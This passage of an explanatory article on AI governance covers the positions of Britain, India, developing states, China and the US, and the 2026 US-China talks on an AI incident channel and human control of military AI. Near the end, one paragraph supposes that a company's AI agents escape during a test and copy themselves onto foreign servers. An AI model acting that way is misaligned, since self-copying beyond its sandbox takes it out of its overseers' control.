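In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries supported, including China and India. The United States appeared to want less from the declaration, while Britain appeared to want more. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

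Critics suspected that Britain was really following the United States. Chatham House offers some support for this, finding that the Labour government promised AI regulation but concentrated on American investment and a business environment more like America's. That month Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, emphasizing dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons.

Britain's tone has since changed too. In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that the only way forward was "resilience". A year later Ed Miliband, as foreign secretary, told it that governments couldn't leave the protection of the public to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The presidency will be a useful test of the new tone, because Britain will help set the agenda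 for a group that includes both the United States and China.

In December 2025 more than 100 British legislators backed a call by ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Britain could pass such rules by itself, but they would have limited effect on developers based in California. Google DeepMind, another leading developer, is based in London.

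### India and states outside the leading group

Most countries will never train a frontier model, and their governments worry at least as much about exclusion as about catastrophe. At the Security Council in September 2025, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled that Africa had suffered from earlier inventions such as gunpowder. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. By those figures, the rest of the world has about 22 times as much capacity per person as Africa.

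Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Panama's foreign minister urgently asked for an international regulatory framework for developing and using AI, including equal access to it. A cap on AI training could appeal to Panama, which would lose little from it, but other governments might see it as a way for rich countries to keep their lead.

Many governments are cautious about regulating AI because they depend on other countries for it. Chatham House observes that developing countries rely on the United States or China for the technology, and that even middle-sized powers have become less interested in strict rules because they fear losing access. A government that hopes an American company will build a data centre in its country has a reason not to vote for inspecting that company.

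India has tried to lead this group. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the first in the global series to be held in a developing country. The summits' names reflect a shift in emphasis, from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in India. The Delhi declaration dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI, and included a voluntary charter on wider access to it. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including Britain, China and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. In Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government could still endorse the declaration because it imposed no obligations.

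India's government decided in 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now. The country has a large software industry and wants more computing power, so strict limits would be costly. Indian digital rights groups have argued that voluntary commitments are too weak, but their main concerns are surveillance and discrimination, which a treaty on superintelligence would do little to address.

Russia is unusual in having a Security Council veto but no leading AI developer. In September 2025, its delegate said AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy, but warned that rich countries would get most of the benefit. This position is close to that of developing countries and places no obligations on Russia.

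### What "governance" and "safety" mean

Nearly every government says AI should be safe, and most say it needs some kind of governance. They can agree on this wording because they mean different things by "safe" and "governance".

When American officials reject "global governance", they mean an international authority with power over American companies. They support sharing test methods with other governments, which they call "cooperation". Chinese officials use "governance" more broadly, to include helping poorer countries use AI and opposing technical barriers, as well as state control over companies and their products' output. EU officials mainly mean laws that courts and regulators can apply, with fines for those who break them.

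Governments also mean different things by "safety". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese promise to make AI "safe" can mean making products reliable, protecting computer networks or protecting the state. American and British officials increasingly prefer the word "security", by which they mean protection from threats such as hackers and biological weapons. European law treats AI partly as a product that mustn't injure people or violate their rights.

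Three imaginary systems show how much this matters:

| System | Washington | Beijing | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that repeats criticism of the ruling party | Free speech | A safety failure that the developer must prevent | Mostly free speech |
| Software that ranks job applicants unfairly | A matter for discrimination law | Harm from a biased algorithm, which the state may correct | A high-risk product that needs checks before sale |
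| A model that can break into power stations | A threat to national security | A threat to national security and social order | A systemic risk that the developer must assess and reduce |

These are the usual positions, and each has exceptions. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered that models bought by the federal government be free of what he considers left-wing bias, so his administration does care about the content of chatbots' answers.

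Only the last row looks like a basis for a common rule, which fits Shlomit Wagman's proposal for a pact limited to preventing catastrophe. A treaty that committed governments only to "ensure AI safety" would let each one decide which row it meant. China could report removing criticism of the Party from a chatbot as a safety improvement, and the United States could report making its laboratories harder to hack.

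The United States and China are likely to misunderstand each other even when both are sincere. War on the Rocks notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the Communist Party's own security. If an American negotiator asked Beijing to share its "safety incidents", Beijing might send a list of deepfakes, or refuse because the list would reveal what the Party fears.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

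Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The following night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

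The Chinese account was looser. As War on the Rocks quotes it, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese accounts of this meeting and the next refer to "AI".

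On 16 November, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The restriction affects Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they can't buy the chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

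When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered farm exports, Iran and Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

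Bessent was more specific on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which mentions human control of AI but not the military. VOA confirms that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

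| Point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Continued dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written accounts of the September summit |
| Human control of AI in general | China's written accounts of both meetings |
| A channel for serious incidents | The White House fact sheet, and Bessent's speech of 10 November |
| The term "super intelligence" | The White House fact sheet |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, as something he expected |
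| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview on 20 November |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference on 20 November |
| Limits on training, inspections or penalties | Neither government |

A point that only one side reports may still be true, because governments often leave sensitive matters out of public statements. China hasn't publicly denied Bessent's account. But it put very little in writing, and in a dispute it could say that it had promised nothing more.

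The military understanding would be important if it held. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend this to ordinary weapons. According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between them in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

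Yet Bessent's two phrases cover different cases. Warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. A rule that people must take part in "any" military decision might prohibit these guns. A rule that covers only "major" actions would probably allow them, but then each navy could decide what is major. An officer who approves a target in two seconds because the computer recommended it is also "involved", though he has hardly made a decision. In September 2025 António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, which would be a much stronger commitment than Bessent's remark on television.

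The incident channel has similar gaps. If a Chinese company's agents escaped during a test and copied themselves onto servers in Ohio, Beijing would presumably be expected to call Washington. It is much less clear whether Beijing should call if the company caught the agents before they escaped. That warning might be more useful, because American companies could check for the same fault, but it might also reveal how capable the Chinese model was. No published text specifies which of these cases officials should report, or how quickly.

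Chatham House expects a lasting system of AI governance to emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than coordinating. The events of 2026 partly support this. After a summer of incidents, a president who had called fears about AI a hoax agreed to a hotline and later announced guardrails. But between the two he tightened chip controls, and China made no concessions on speed. If Chatham House is right, the attack on Hugging Face was a serious enough crisis to get governments to talk, but not to get them to agree to limits.

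Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. They could show that the guardrails exist most simply by publishing the same text in Chinese and English.
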